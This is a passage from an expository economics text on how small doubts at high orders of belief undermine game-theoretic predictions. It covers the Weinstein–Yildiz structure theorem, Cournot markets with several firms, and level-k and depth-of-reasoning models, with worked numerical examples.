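The proof builds a chain of types that starts from one with a dominant action. In the retail example, suppose there is no subsidy for North, but a large enough one would make that town the leader's best choice whatever the follower does.

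| Type | Belief | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, subsidised | Takes it as common knowledge that there is a subsidy for North | North |
| Follower, one step up | Is sure there is no subsidy and that it faces the leader above | North |
| Leader, two steps up | Is sure there is no subsidy and that it faces the follower above | South |
| Follower, three steps up | Is sure there is no subsidy and that it faces the leader above | South |
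| Leader, four steps up | Is sure there is no subsidy and that it faces the follower above | North |

The leader in the last row is sure that there is no subsidy, sure that the follower is sure of this, and so on through four orders. Its only rationalizable action is to go North. If the chain starts with a subsidy for South instead, every town in the table switches, so the last leader goes South. The two leaders have identical beliefs up to the fourth order and differ only at the fifth. Longer chains can move the difference to any higher order.

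The general construction has the same steps. A rationalizable action is a best response to some belief about the others' actions, and those actions have survived earlier rounds of removal. For each of those actions, the previous stage supplied a type that can take only that action. The new type keeps the original's beliefs about payoffs but expects to face opponents of these types, so it has only one belief about what they will do and only one best response.

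If the action only ties for best, Weinstein and Yildiz first break the tie by having the type assign a tiny probability to the parameter value at which the action is dominant. Because of this change, the theorem guarantees only that low-order beliefs stay almost the same, not that they stay identical.

As in the standards game, each type in the table need only think it more likely than not that it faces the type above, and otherwise expect a rival with ordinary payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove the result for models in which all beliefs come from one shared probability distribution, as in both email games, so it does not depend on players starting from contradictory opinions. They rely on a finding by the economist Barton Lipman that a shared distribution places almost no restriction on beliefs up to any finite order.

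The theorem also makes multiplicity look less common. A type with a single rationalizable action keeps it after any small enough change in its beliefs, and every type has such types arbitrarily close by. Types with several rationalizable actions lie on the borders between regions where each of those actions is the only rationalizable one. Weinstein and Yildiz call this a "knife-edge" case, but they warn against concluding that few real players are in it, because that depends on how one measures "few". Still, a researcher who finds several rationalizable actions can never rule out that one more order of belief would have left only one, and she cannot know in advance which one.

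### Why a better selection rule does not help

When a game has several equilibria, economists usually choose one with a rule called a refinement. Pareto dominance selects the equilibrium that is best for everybody, which in the investment game is investing. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that requires less confidence in the other player, which is waiting, because waiting requires only 40 per cent confidence and investing requires 60.

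Neither Pareto dominance nor risk dominance gives a robust prediction. In the first email game, waiting is the only rationalizable action, so even a researcher who believes in Pareto dominance has to predict waiting. In the second, only investing is rationalizable, so a researcher who believes in risk dominance has to predict investment. When only one action is rationalizable, every rule for choosing among rationalizable actions selects it, and which action that is depends on beliefs the researcher has not observed.

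Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a refinement's prediction is robust if and only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy in the model. A researcher could therefore make any robust prediction without the refinement. In the retail example, the prediction that nobody opens in East is robust, but the prediction that the leader goes North half the time is not.

Carlsson and van Damme (1993) made a well-known attempt to justify risk dominance by letting each player observe the parameter with a little noise. In the investment game, consider a firm whose signal x is exactly at the cut-off between investing and waiting. It expects the other firm to wait with probability ½, the chance that the other firm's signal is lower, so its expected payoff from investing is x − 5 × ½. The cut-off is therefore 2.5. When θ is 2, both firms see signals near 2 and wait, however small the noise.

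The probability of one half is an assumption about the noise. In an example that Weinstein and Yildiz take from Izmalkov and Yildiz, each firm thinks there is a chance q that the other has received the more favourable signal, and the cut-off is 5(1 − q). Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the cut-off from 2.5 to 1.5, so both firms invest when θ is 2. As the noise shrinks, q has less and less effect on the firms' beliefs at every order, but the cut-off stays at 1.5. Because q measures how optimistic each firm thinks the other is, the example gives investor sentiment a precise role that it lacks when q is fixed at one half.

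### Does it matter how the beliefs arose?

Kajii and Morris (1997) instead judge closeness by how likely the original payoffs were before anybody learned anything, and ask whether an equilibrium survives when that probability is very high. The pessimistic email game still overturns investing when the bad state had only a 1 per cent chance to begin with, provided messages are reliable enough. The optimistic game overturns waiting only if the excellent state had an initial chance of more than one in seven. Messages must also get lost more than a third of the time, since otherwise no firm reaches 60 per cent confidence. So waiting is robust in Kajii and Morris's sense, and investing is not.

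Weinstein and Yildiz accept this where there really was an earlier stage, with probabilities that the researcher knows. Their example shows how much knowing these probabilities helps. Suppose a researcher thinks that common knowledge and the two email games, each with an even chance of losing a message, are equally likely. She then finds that both firms have ten orders of knowledge that θ is 2. In either email game, the chance of this is only 1 in 2,048, so she can be 99.9 per cent sure of common knowledge and can apply her favourite refinement.

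Their theorem is meant for situations where the players simply have beliefs and the modeller added the earlier stage as a device. Many business decisions seem to fit this description, because firms' opinions of each other don't come from a known distribution. Still, a researcher with even a rough idea of how firms formed their beliefs knows more than the theorem assumes.

### Markets where one action survives

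The structure theorem is consistent with the exponential bound on higher-order beliefs. Under global stability, each type has only one rationalizable action, so there are no others that a doubt at a very high order could select. Weinstein and Yildiz connect the two results through a rule for nice games, in which each action is a number in an interval and each payoff is continuous and strictly concave in the player's own action. In any equilibrium where every action is taken by some type, a researcher who knows only a player's first k orders of belief can rule out exactly the actions that k rounds of removal eliminate.

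The same rule holds for the investment game and most other games with finitely many actions. The table compares the investment game with the Cournot duopoly in which demand is 12 and production costs nothing. It assumes that firms with unusual beliefs might produce anything from 0 to 12.

| Orders of belief known | Cournot output that remains possible | Investment choices that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
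| 1 | 0 to 6 | Invest or wait |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | Invest or wait |
| 3 | 3 to 4.5 | Invest or wait |
| 4 | 3.75 to 4.5 | Invest or wait |

The Cournot output approaches 4, but in the investment game the researcher can keep asking about higher-order beliefs forever without learning anything about what the firms will do.

### When some payoffs are out of the question

The richness assumption is strong. In an auction, it requires every bid, however foolish, to be the best one in some state of the world. Penta (2013) observes in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that bidders could then no longer take it for granted that everyone understands the rules or prefers to pay less.

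An analyst who can rule out some payoffs may again be able to make a prediction. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ is either −2 or 2, so that investing alone is never profitable. The pessimistic chain can still start, but the optimistic one cannot, because it must begin with a firm that would invest alone. Everybody waiting is an equilibrium whatever the firms believe, so no change in beliefs can make investing the only reasonable choice. A rule that always picks waiting is therefore robust, and one that picks investing is not.

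Often, though, the problem returns in full with only a few extreme states. In Penta's main example, two people each propose a quantity of a public good, 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and society provides the average. Both want the average to equal θ, which can take the same five values. Proposing 0 is dominant when θ is 0, and proposing 1 is dominant when θ is 1, but no other proposal is ever dominant. A person who is sure that θ is ¼ and that the other will propose 0 should still propose ½. If she instead thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or ¼, she should propose ¼. Similar reasoning leads to ¾ when she is sure the other will propose 1. Chains of reasoning that start from 0 and 1 therefore reach every proposal, and any rationalizable proposal can become the only rationalizable one.

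Penta's general result covers any action that such a chain can reach, if the beliefs that justify that action also concern only actions that chains can reach. In the Cournot market with many firms, the subject of the next section, small doubts about payoffs also take the place of the richness assumption.

A different objection is that firms usually know something about payoffs, such as their own costs, while Weinstein and Yildiz's players only have beliefs. *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (Penta, 2012) characterises the robust predictions when players have any kind of information about payoffs. If everyone acts once and simultaneously, the information doesn't change those predictions. The retail chain shows why. If the leader always knows whether it receives a subsidy, the follower in the second row has to believe in the subsidy too. The last leader's beliefs then match the truth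 to three orders instead of four, but a longer chain restores the fourth.

### Games played in stages

When players move in turn, information does matter, because a player may see something it had thought impossible. The player can then give up a belief it was certain of, but not something it knows.

Suppose firm 1 can enter firm 2's market, and firm 2 can respond by fighting or accommodating. In ordinary conditions, entry loses money whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 earns 2 if it accommodates and 1 if it fights. In a boom, entry is always profitable, and firm 2 earns 2 if it accommodates and 3 if it fights. Now suppose firm 2 is certain that conditions are ordinary and that firm 1 thinks so too, but firm 1 enters. Firm 2 accommodates if it knows its own payoffs, but if it was only certain of them, it may conclude from the entry that there is a boom, and fight. *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic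 Environments* (Penta, 2009) uses a similar example to show that replacing knowledge with certainty can change the prediction in a game with stages, though not in a game where players act only once.

Penta's solution is a version of rationalizability for such games. Players start out certain that the others are rational, and each must respond optimally at every point its own plan allows the game to reach. After a surprise, a player may believe anything that fits what it knows and has seen, including that its rival is irrational. These requirements are weak, but no stronger ones give robust predictions if all assumptions of common knowledge about payoffs are in doubt.

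A doubt at a very high order can undermine forward induction, the practice of interpreting a rival's surprising move as a sensible one. Suppose firm 1 earns 2 by staying out. If it enters with a good product, it earns 3 if firm 2 accommodates and 0 if firm 2 fights. If it enters with a poor product, it earns at most 1. Firm 2 sees the entry but not the quality, and wants to fight only if the product is probably poor. By forward induction, firm 2 should reason that firm 1 would not give up 2 to launch a poor product, so the product must be good. Firm 2 therefore accommodates, and firm 1 enters because it expects this.

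Now suppose that a contract might force firm 1 to launch a poor product. A firm 2 that thinks it probably faces such a rival will fight, so an ordinary firm 1 that expects to meet this firm 2 stays out. Another firm 2 is 97 per cent sure that it faces this ordinary firm 1, and gives a 2 per cent chance to a firm 1 bound by the contract and 1 per cent to some other ordinary firm 1. If it sees entry, it can rule out the firm 1 that stays out, which leaves at least a two-thirds chance of a poor product, so it fights too. The same reasoning applies at each further step, and every ordinary firm 1 stays out. This result holds even if the 2 and 1 per cent shrink towards zero in proportion.

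Much of the recent work is about which predictions survive when the analyst assumes some facts about payoffs. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, finds that a formal version of forward induction is robust once the analyst fixes which payoffs the players can regard as possible, though it rules out nothing extra if they can regard every payoff as possible. Wang also shows that a structure theorem holds in such games exactly when every rationalizable plan of every type is the only rationalizable plan of some type with the same information.

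Holding some payoffs fixed may not help much when firms compete repeatedly. By the folk theorem, patient firms in a repeated pricing game can sustain anything from fierce competition to full collusion. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, prove that no assumption about which outcome they will choose is robust, including the one economists often make, that firms will settle on the most profitable. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, there are types with nearly the same beliefs for whom those payoffs are the only rationalizable ones. This holds even if those types take the repeated game and its discount rate as common knowledge.

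## What can be predicted in a market with many firms?

The structure theorem does not limit prediction in the Cournot duopoly, because reasoning about the rival leaves each firm with only one output. But Weinstein and Yildiz show in their 2011 paper on nice games that with enough firms, a tiny doubt about demand at a very high order of belief can move a firm's output anywhere between zero and the monopoly level.

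### Four firms

Suppose n firms sell the same good and have the same constant unit cost. Let θ be the price at which buyers stop buying, minus that cost. As before, a firm's best response is θ/2 minus half its rivals' total output. If each rival makes one more unit, the firm cuts its own output by b = (n − 1)/2, which must be below 1 for global stability. Since b is 0.5 for two firms, 1 for three and 1.5 for four, only a duopoly meets this condition.

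If θ is 1, the formulas in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Imperfect Competition* give an equilibrium output of 1/(n + 1) for each of n firms and 0.5 for a monopolist. Four firms therefore produce 0.2 each, and this is the only equilibrium if θ is common knowledge.

Suppose a firm is sure only that each rival will make between 0.19 and 0.21. The rivals' total is then between 0.57 and 0.63, so the firm's best response is between 0.185 and 0.215. If its rivals might reason the same way, the firm has to allow for each of them making any amount in this wider range, which widens its own range again.

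| Round of best responses | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.251 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.314 |
| 7 | 0.029 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.456 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

The error grows by half in each round until the lowest output reaches zero in round eight. A firm that expects its rivals to produce nothing will then produce the monopoly output. In a duopoly, the same initial error of 0.01 would shrink to 0.00002 after nine rounds.

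The weight on higher-order expectations grows at the same rate. In the duopoly, a rise of 0.01 in a firm's tenth-order expectation of demand changes its output by about 0.00001. With four firms, the same rise changes output by 0.19, which is nearly everything the firm makes.

### From a small doubt to a shutdown

A small doubt about demand is enough to produce the initial error. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ lies between 0.98 and 1.02. A firm that is sure θ is 1.02, but thinks its rivals take it as common knowledge that θ is 1, expects them to make 0.2 each, so it makes 0.21. A firm that is sure θ is 0.98, and thinks the same about its rivals, makes 0.19.

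A firm that is sure θ is 1 and that all three of its rivals are like the firm that makes 0.21 makes 0.185. A firm that is sure θ is 1 and that all its rivals are like the firm that makes 0.185 makes 0.2225, and so on. The outputs in this chain are alternately the low and high ends of the ranges in the table.

The firm nine steps up the chain is sure that θ is 1, sure that its rivals are sure of it, and so on through nine orders. It shuts down because it expects each rival to make 0.456. In the chain that starts from 0.19, the firm nine steps up has the same nine orders of belief but makes 0.5, so a researcher could not tell the two firms apart by asking about those nine orders.

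Outputs in between are possible too. Suppose a firm ten steps up is sure that θ is 1 and that each of its rivals is one of the two firms just described. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that exactly one rival will make 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance that none will. It therefore expects its rivals to make 0.4 in total, so it makes 0.3.

The chains can be any length, with outputs alternating between 0 and 0.5, so the original doubt can be at any order of belief. Knowing demand more precisely helps little. If θ were certain to lie within 0.0002 of 1 instead of within 0.02, the range would take only eleven more rounds to reach 0 to 0.5.

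Three firms are a borderline case because b is exactly 1, so an error neither grows nor shrinks, but small doubts can still add up. If firms in the early part of the chain are alternately sure that θ is 1.02 and 0.98, each step moves output 0.01 further from the equilibrium output of 0.25. After 25 steps, output alternates between 0 and 0.5, no matter how many later firms are sure that θ is 1.

### The theorem for nice games

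The rule for nice games in the last section applied to equilibria in which every action is taken by some type. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove a version without that condition, using what they call local rationalizability. It starts from a chosen set of actions instead of all possible ones. We find the best responses to every belief about rivals who choose from that set, then repeat the step with those best responses as the new set, and so on. Unlike ordinary rationalizability, which can only remove actions, the local version can also add them, as it did in the four-firm market.

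The theorem applies to any equilibrium that assigns one action to each belief hierarchy. If we start with all the actions that some type takes in that equilibrium and apply best responses k times, using the player's first k orders of belief, we get exactly the set of actions that a researcher who knows only those k orders cannot rule out.

The proof constructs a new type, as in the proof of the structure theorem, but takes the rival types from the fixed equilibrium. Suppose a researcher knows only what a firm believes about θ, and an output of 0.3 is a best response to some forecast in which some type produces each rival output in that equilibrium. We can construct a type that has the same belief about θ and expects to face the types that produce those outputs, so it produces 0.3. If the researcher knows the firm's beliefs up to a higher order k, we choose rival types whose beliefs up to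 order k − 1 also match what the firm believes about them.

This argument depends on equilibrium, because in equilibrium every type responds to the same rule for its rivals' behaviour. If the firms' actions were only rationalizable, the new type might expect its rivals to follow a different rule, and it might not make 0.3.

The argument also depends on the game being nice. Battigalli explains that in a nice game, any action that is a best response to an uncertain forecast is also a best response to a definite one, whatever the players' attitudes to risk. Weinstein and Yildiz extend this property to games with uncertain payoffs, where the definite forecast can specify a different action for each state and each type of rival. The argument therefore needs only a finite list of rival types. Without this property, a forecast that spread probability over infinitely many outputs could require infinitely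 many rival types, and the new type's beliefs might then not be mathematically well defined.

Unlike the structure theorem, this one does not need every action to be dominant in some state. The chain starts from outputs that the equilibrium assigns to firms with slightly unusual beliefs about demand, and it continues through the firms' responses to one another. Because each belief has only one best response, there are no ties to break, so the new type's first k orders of belief can match the original's exactly.

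### A confident researcher and a sceptic

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem about Cournot markets assumes that all firms have the same constant unit cost and that demand always leads a firm to cut its output when its rivals expand. Let λ be the smallest cut a firm makes when its rivals' total output rises by one unit. The proof works when there are more than 1 + 1/λ firms. With linear demand, λ is ½, so four firms are enough. If λ were ¼, it would take six.

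With that many firms, a researcher cannot rule out any output from zero to the monopoly level for any firm. This is true no matter which equilibrium she assumes, how many orders of mutual knowledge she assumes, or how narrow the range is within which payoffs are common knowledge.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with two researchers. One is confident that the exact value of θ is common knowledge, and predicts that each firm in the four-firm market will produce 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The other is an "arbitrarily generous skeptic". He might agree that θ is mutual knowledge to the thousandth order, and that it is common knowledge that θ is within a millionth of 1. He also accepts the same equilibrium. But he can predict only that no firm will produce more than 0.5, which follows from profit maximisation alone, so for him total output could be anything from 0 to 2. Buyers would take only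 1 unit at a price equal to cost.

As the usual view holds, entry moves the equilibrium closer to perfect competition, but it also makes the equilibrium prediction more dependent on firms' exact expectations. With 99 firms, each produces 0.01 and the price is 0.01 above cost. If one of those firms expects its rivals to produce one per cent more than that, its own best output falls by about half.

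Weinstein and Yildiz relied on a richness assumption in their 2004 working paper. They wanted to know whether an assumption weaker than common knowledge could exclude the types that contradict a model's prediction. The later theorem shows that restricting payoffs to a narrow range is not enough to exclude them in this market, so a researcher would have to restrict the firms' beliefs about each other.

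A prediction can be fragile even if small errors fade near the equilibrium. Suppose two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and when θ is 1, each partner's best effort is the square root of the other's. Full effort by both is an equilibrium, and an error near it shrinks by about half each round. If one partner expects 0.9, she chooses about 0.95. But zero effort by both is also an equilibrium. Weinstein and Yildiz construct an equilibrium in which the partners make full effort if it is common knowledge that θ is 1, but no effort in versions of the email game where they know it only to some finite order. Stability near the predicted outcome is necessary but not sufficient for a robust prediction. Global stability rules out this problem because it restricts responses everywhere.

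### Bernheim's result

Rationality alone predicts little in a Cournot market with several firms. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) showed that in a linear Cournot market with three or more firms, any output up to the monopoly level is rationalizable.

No firm makes more than 0.5, whatever it expects its rivals to make. But if a firm expects two rivals to make 0.5 each, its best response is to make nothing, so the second round of elimination removes no more outputs. Bernheim drew on work by Theocharis (1960) on firms that respond in each period to what their rivals did in the previous one. With two such firms, outputs converge to equilibrium, but with three or more they need not. Bernheim's calculation uses the same arithmetic, but his firms reason through the steps before the market opens.

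In 1992, Basu published a more general version of Bernheim's result that does not require linear demand or costs. In both versions, firms can agree completely about demand and costs and still mispredict each other's output. An economist who assumes that the firms are in equilibrium rules out such mistakes and can therefore ignore the result.

Weinstein and Yildiz adapt Basu's argument to start from outputs close to equilibrium, and the firms in their theorem all follow the same equilibrium rule. A firm that shuts down in the four-firm market therefore correctly predicts how each type of rival behaves. If its output looks strange to the confident researcher, that is because she is wrong about which types the firm expects to face.

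### When the number of consumers grows too

The cases so far add firms but keep the same customers. Börgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, instead study markets where consumers and firms increase in the same proportion and each firm's marginal cost rises with its output. They find that a single output can then be the only one that survives repeated elimination of dominated outputs, even with a very large number of firms.

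Börgers and Janssen's condition comes from the cobweb model of introductory economics, in which producers plan this year's output assuming last year's price will continue. A high price leads to a large crop, which lowers the price and leads to a small crop the next year. These swings die out if supply responds less strongly to price than demand does. Börgers and Janssen prove that, apart from borderline cases, one output survives in large enough markets if the cobweb process always settles down. If it does not, a range of outputs survives, however large the market.

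For example, suppose each firm brings its own group of consumers, so the price is 1 minus the average output per firm. Suppose also that each extra unit a firm makes raises its marginal cost by 2. A one-unit rise in price then raises supply per firm by half a unit and lowers demand per firm by one unit, so the cobweb process settles down. If each extra unit instead raises marginal cost by only ½, the same price rise raises supply per firm by two units, and the process does not settle down. The table shows b, the change in a firm's best response when each of its rivals changes output by one unit.

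| Number of firms | Same consumers, constant marginal cost | Same consumers, marginal cost rises by 2 | More consumers, marginal cost rises by 2 | More consumers, marginal cost rises by ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.41 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 24.75 | 0.49 | 1.90 |

If every rival of a firm in a large market makes one more unit, the price falls by almost 1. The firm then cuts its output until its marginal cost has fallen by about as much. If marginal cost rises by 2 with each unit, the firm cuts about half a unit. In this version b never exceeds 0.5, whether the market has ten firms or ten thousand, so seven orders of belief are enough to predict output to within one per cent of its range, as in the linear duopoly.

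Both changes are necessary. With constant marginal cost, adding consumers leaves b at (n − 1)/2, because a firm's marginal cost does not fall when it makes less. If marginal cost rises with output but the number of consumers stays the same, b still grows without limit as firms enter. Börgers and Janssen suggest that this explains Bernheim's result. As firms enter a market of fixed size, total supply becomes increasingly responsive to price, and a cobweb process with a nearly flat supply curve cannot converge. They call this an intuition, since Bernheim's result does not formally follow from theirs.

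Puu (2008) reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Stability of Cournot Equilibrium when the Number of Competitors Increases* by limiting how much each firm can produce. With constant marginal cost, every entrant could supply the whole market. If each firm's capacity instead shrinks as the number of firms grows, adding firms no longer makes the equilibrium unstable.

The appropriate model depends on the comparison an economist wants to make. If a government removes a barrier to entry, more firms compete for the same customers, and the sceptic's objection becomes stronger. If she compares a small country with a large one, the large country has more customers as well as more firms, and the prediction may be safe in both. So besides the number of firms, she needs to know how quickly their costs rise and how strongly their customers respond to price.

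### Possible and likely outputs

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem shows that a researcher cannot rule out certain outputs, but it does not give their probability. Bernheim similarly noted that the extreme outputs in his own result depend on "extreme (perhaps improbable) conjectures".

At every step of the four-firm chain, the firm was sure that all three rivals had the same unusual beliefs. Suppose instead that it expects only a share p of its rivals to have them, and the rest to take it as common knowledge that θ is 1. The error changes by a factor of 1.5p at each step, so it grows only if p is above two-thirds. If the firm expects just one of its three rivals to have the unusual beliefs, the error halves at each step, as it does in a duopoly.

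Large departures from equilibrium therefore require firms to expect most of the industry to make much the same mistake. The effect of doubting one competitor's market research would fade, but the effect of suspecting that nearly every firm had misread the same forecast might not. The share of rivals needed for an error to grow falls as the number of firms rises. In a linear market with eleven firms and constant costs, b is 5, so an error grows if each firm expects just over a fifth of its rivals to share the unusual beliefs.

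Experiments give some idea of what people do when reasoning alone does not determine the outcome. In *Adaptive versus eductive learning* (Bao and Duffy, 2016), participants forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. They knew that the price would be 60 minus a multiple of the forecast, plus a small random shock. If the multiple is 0.5, a forecast of 40 is self-fulfilling, and a forecast of 42 leads to a price of about 39, which is half as far from 40. If the multiple is 2, the self-fulfilling forecast is 20, and a forecast of 21 leads to a price of about 18, which is twice as far from 20.

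When errors shrank, prices reliably converged to the self-fulfilling level, sometimes in the first period. When errors grew and three participants set the price together, some markets converged within 50 periods, but most did not. Participants who set the price alone did not have this problem, which suggests that the difficulty was in predicting other people.

The experiment supports the view that this kind of instability matters in practice, but it does not test the theorem directly. The participants had no reason to doubt the rule that determined the price, so beliefs about each other's beliefs about demand played no part. They also saw the price after each period and could correct their forecasts, whereas a firm in the four-firm market chooses its output only once.

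## Does the sensitivity disappear if reasoning is limited?

In the four-firm market, a firm shut down because of an unusual tenth-order belief. Few managers can have tenth-order beliefs at all, so a theory driven by them may describe nobody. Rubinstein had this worry about his own email game. He found it hard to imagine that players who had exchanged many messages would still play safe, and he suspected that the paradox arises because people don't reason by mathematical induction. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, quote an older version of the objection from the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1935 that the chain of guessed reactions "breaks off comparatively soon". *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) surveys two research traditions that developed in parallel and reports that both find that people rarely reason more than two levels deep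 in practice.

Even if reasoning stops early, behaviour may still be hard to predict, because a researcher needs to know where it stops and what people assume at that point.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

The most common models of limited reasoning sort players into levels. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, called the anchor, without thinking about anyone else. In the level-k model, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects to meet all the levels below its own, in proportion to their shares of the population.

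In the Cournot market where the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, a firm's best response is 6 minus half its rivals' total output. If a level-0 firm makes 3 units, half the monopoly output, then in a duopoly a level-1 firm makes 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and a level-2 firm makes 6 − 2.25 = 3.75. In the cognitive hierarchy model, if all levels are equally common, a level-2 firm expects its rival to make 3 or 4.5 with equal chance, so it makes 4.125.

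| Level | Two firms, level-k | Two firms, cognitive hierarchy | Four firms, level-k | Four firms, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 3.75 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 4.06 | 0.38 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 5.44 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 3.98 | 4.02 | 6 | 2.40 |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the duopoly, a researcher who gets a firm's level wrong makes only a small error. With four firms, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1.5, so the level-k outputs swing more and more widely until they alternate between zero and the monopoly output. The researcher therefore needs to know whether a firm is at level 4 or level 5, though she no longer needs its tenth-order belief. The cognitive hierarchy outputs settle down because a firm that expects its rivals to be at a mixture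 of levels doesn't expect them all to make the same mistake.

Shallow reasoning limits the effect of doubts about demand. If level-0 firms made the equilibrium output of 2.4, and no firm misjudged demand by more than 2 per cent, a level-2 firm in the four-firm market would make between 2.1 and 2.7 units. But the output assumed for level-0 firms now matters more than those doubts did. If they make 3 units, as in the table, a level-2 firm makes 3.75 even if everyone is right about demand.

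The email game shows the same trade-off. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) proves that the predictions of level-k and cognitive hierarchy models don't depend on players' very high-order beliefs. Suppose that in the investment game, where each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, a level-0 firm always invests. A level-1 firm invests if it knows the state is good. If firm 1 is level-2 and has received no confirmation, it thinks firm 2 has probably received nothing and will wait, so it waits too. Once a confirmation arrives, firm 1 is sure that firm 2 knows the state is good, so it invests.

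In general, a level-k firm invests if its computer has sent and received at least k messages. Two level-2 firms therefore both invest 98 per cent of the time when the state is good, whereas two firms that reason without limit never invest. However, if level-0 firms always wait, firms at every level wait.

### What a level reveals

Liu and Ziegler connect these models to rationalizability by separating two things that the word "level" conflates: what a player believes about its rival's level, and how many orders of reasoning about rationality the player carries out. A player who believes its rival is at level k − 1 behaves exactly as the level-k model predicts if it reasons through at least k orders. If it reasons through only n orders, with n below k, the model's prediction is no more precise than the one from n rounds of eliminating actions.

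Liu and Ziegler's theorem covers games with finitely many actions, but the same logic works in the duopoly. A researcher who sees a firm make 4.5 units might classify it as level 1. But the firm could also think its rival is at level 3 and have reasoned through only two orders, which leaves any output from 3 to 6 possible. In the April 2026 revision, Liu and Ziegler argue that experimental summaries of people's levels mix up these two explanations.

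A person may stop reasoning because she lacks the ability to go further or because she expects others to stop. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026) note in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* that recent experiments often point to the second explanation. Ability may also not be fixed. In the model in Alaoui and Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014), people act as if they weigh the effort of another step of reasoning against what is at stake, so a firm making a decision about a factory might reason further than a student playing for a few euros.

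Level-k play always survives k rounds of elimination, whatever the anchor, a fact that *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) also uses. Cognitive hierarchy play can fall outside the surviving set. If a level-0 firm in the duopoly makes 8 units, a level-6 firm in the cognitive hierarchy model makes 3.92, although six rounds of elimination leave only outputs between 3.94 and 4.13. This happens because the firm still gives a one-in-six chance to its rival making 8 units, which a single round of elimination rules out.

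Researchers seldom know the anchor. Liu and Ziegler show that if a researcher knows only that each firm expects its rival to be at some lower level, she can rule out only actions that are never a best response to anything. If the firms' reasoning in the duopoly were unlimited, she could predict an output of exactly 4. With limited reasoning, she cannot rule out any output from 0 to 6, however high the firm's level, because even a level-10 firm may think it faces a level-0 rival.

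In a follow-up, *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability*, Liu and Ziegler (2026) study when limited reasoning rules out, for every anchor, an action that rationalizability allows. They let players above level 1 respond to any mixture of the lower levels except level 0. They prove that this can happen only if each player has at least four actions and the two players have at least nine between them. In their example, two of player 1's five actions make sense only if player 2 might choose either of two particular actions, and no anchor makes both of those possible. The investment game and the game with three towns are too small for this, so this kind of limited reasoning can't narrow their predictions unless the researcher knows something about the anchor.

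### When the limits are only a remote possibility

Strzalecki's framework doesn't allow small changes in beliefs about payoffs, so it can't show whether a prediction survives them. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, allow both these changes and doubts about how deeply other players reason.

Heifetz and Kets say that a player has depth k if it has beliefs up to order k and none beyond. Standard models assume that every player has infinite depth and that this is common belief, meaning that everyone is certain of it, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. Heifetz and Kets still give both players infinite depth, but they replace common belief in it with mutual belief to order m. A player with limited depth therefore appears only in the players' beliefs beyond order m.

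The number m can be arbitrarily large, as long as it is finite. The result still holds if everyone has a depth of at least a thousand, so Heifetz and Kets don't need anyone in the actual market to be a poor reasoner.

Suppose θ is 2 in the investment game. A depth-1 firm has a belief about θ but none about its rival's beliefs, and Heifetz and Kets assume that it may expect the rival to do anything. Either choice can therefore be its best response. This holds for any expectation of θ between 0 and 5, so either choice can still be its best response after a slight shift in its beliefs.

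A depth-2 firm that thinks it faces this depth-1 firm can also expect either choice, so both of its own choices are defensible. The same argument applies at every finite depth, then to a firm of infinite depth that thinks its rival's depth is finite, then to a firm that thinks it faces that firm, and so on.

Weinstein and Yildiz's proof of the structure theorem also builds a chain of types, but it starts from a player with a dominant action and passes a single choice up the chain. The chain here starts from a player with two reasonable actions and passes both up. A doubt at a high order cannot change what the depth-1 firm does, because that firm has no higher-order beliefs. A firm that reasons without limit, but thinks its rival's depth is finite, must give less and less probability to greater depths, so a doubt at a very high order has little effect on it either.

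Refinements then become useful again. If all depth-1 firms invest, investing is the only best response for a depth-2 firm that expects to meet them, and the same holds at each greater depth. So there is an equilibrium in which everyone invests, and there is another in which everyone waits. Both are strict, meaning that each type has only one best response, and Heifetz and Kets prove that every strict equilibrium is robust in a class of such models. An economist can therefore use Pareto dominance to predict investment or risk dominance to predict waiting, and small errors about payoffs or depth will not overturn either prediction.

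The same goes for Carlsson and van Damme's argument that a little noise in the firms' observations of θ selects waiting when θ is below 2.5. If the noise is small enough (how small depends on m), both choices remain defensible for almost every θ between 0 and 5. But if the noise is fixed, enough further steps of reasoning bring back the cut-off at 2.5.

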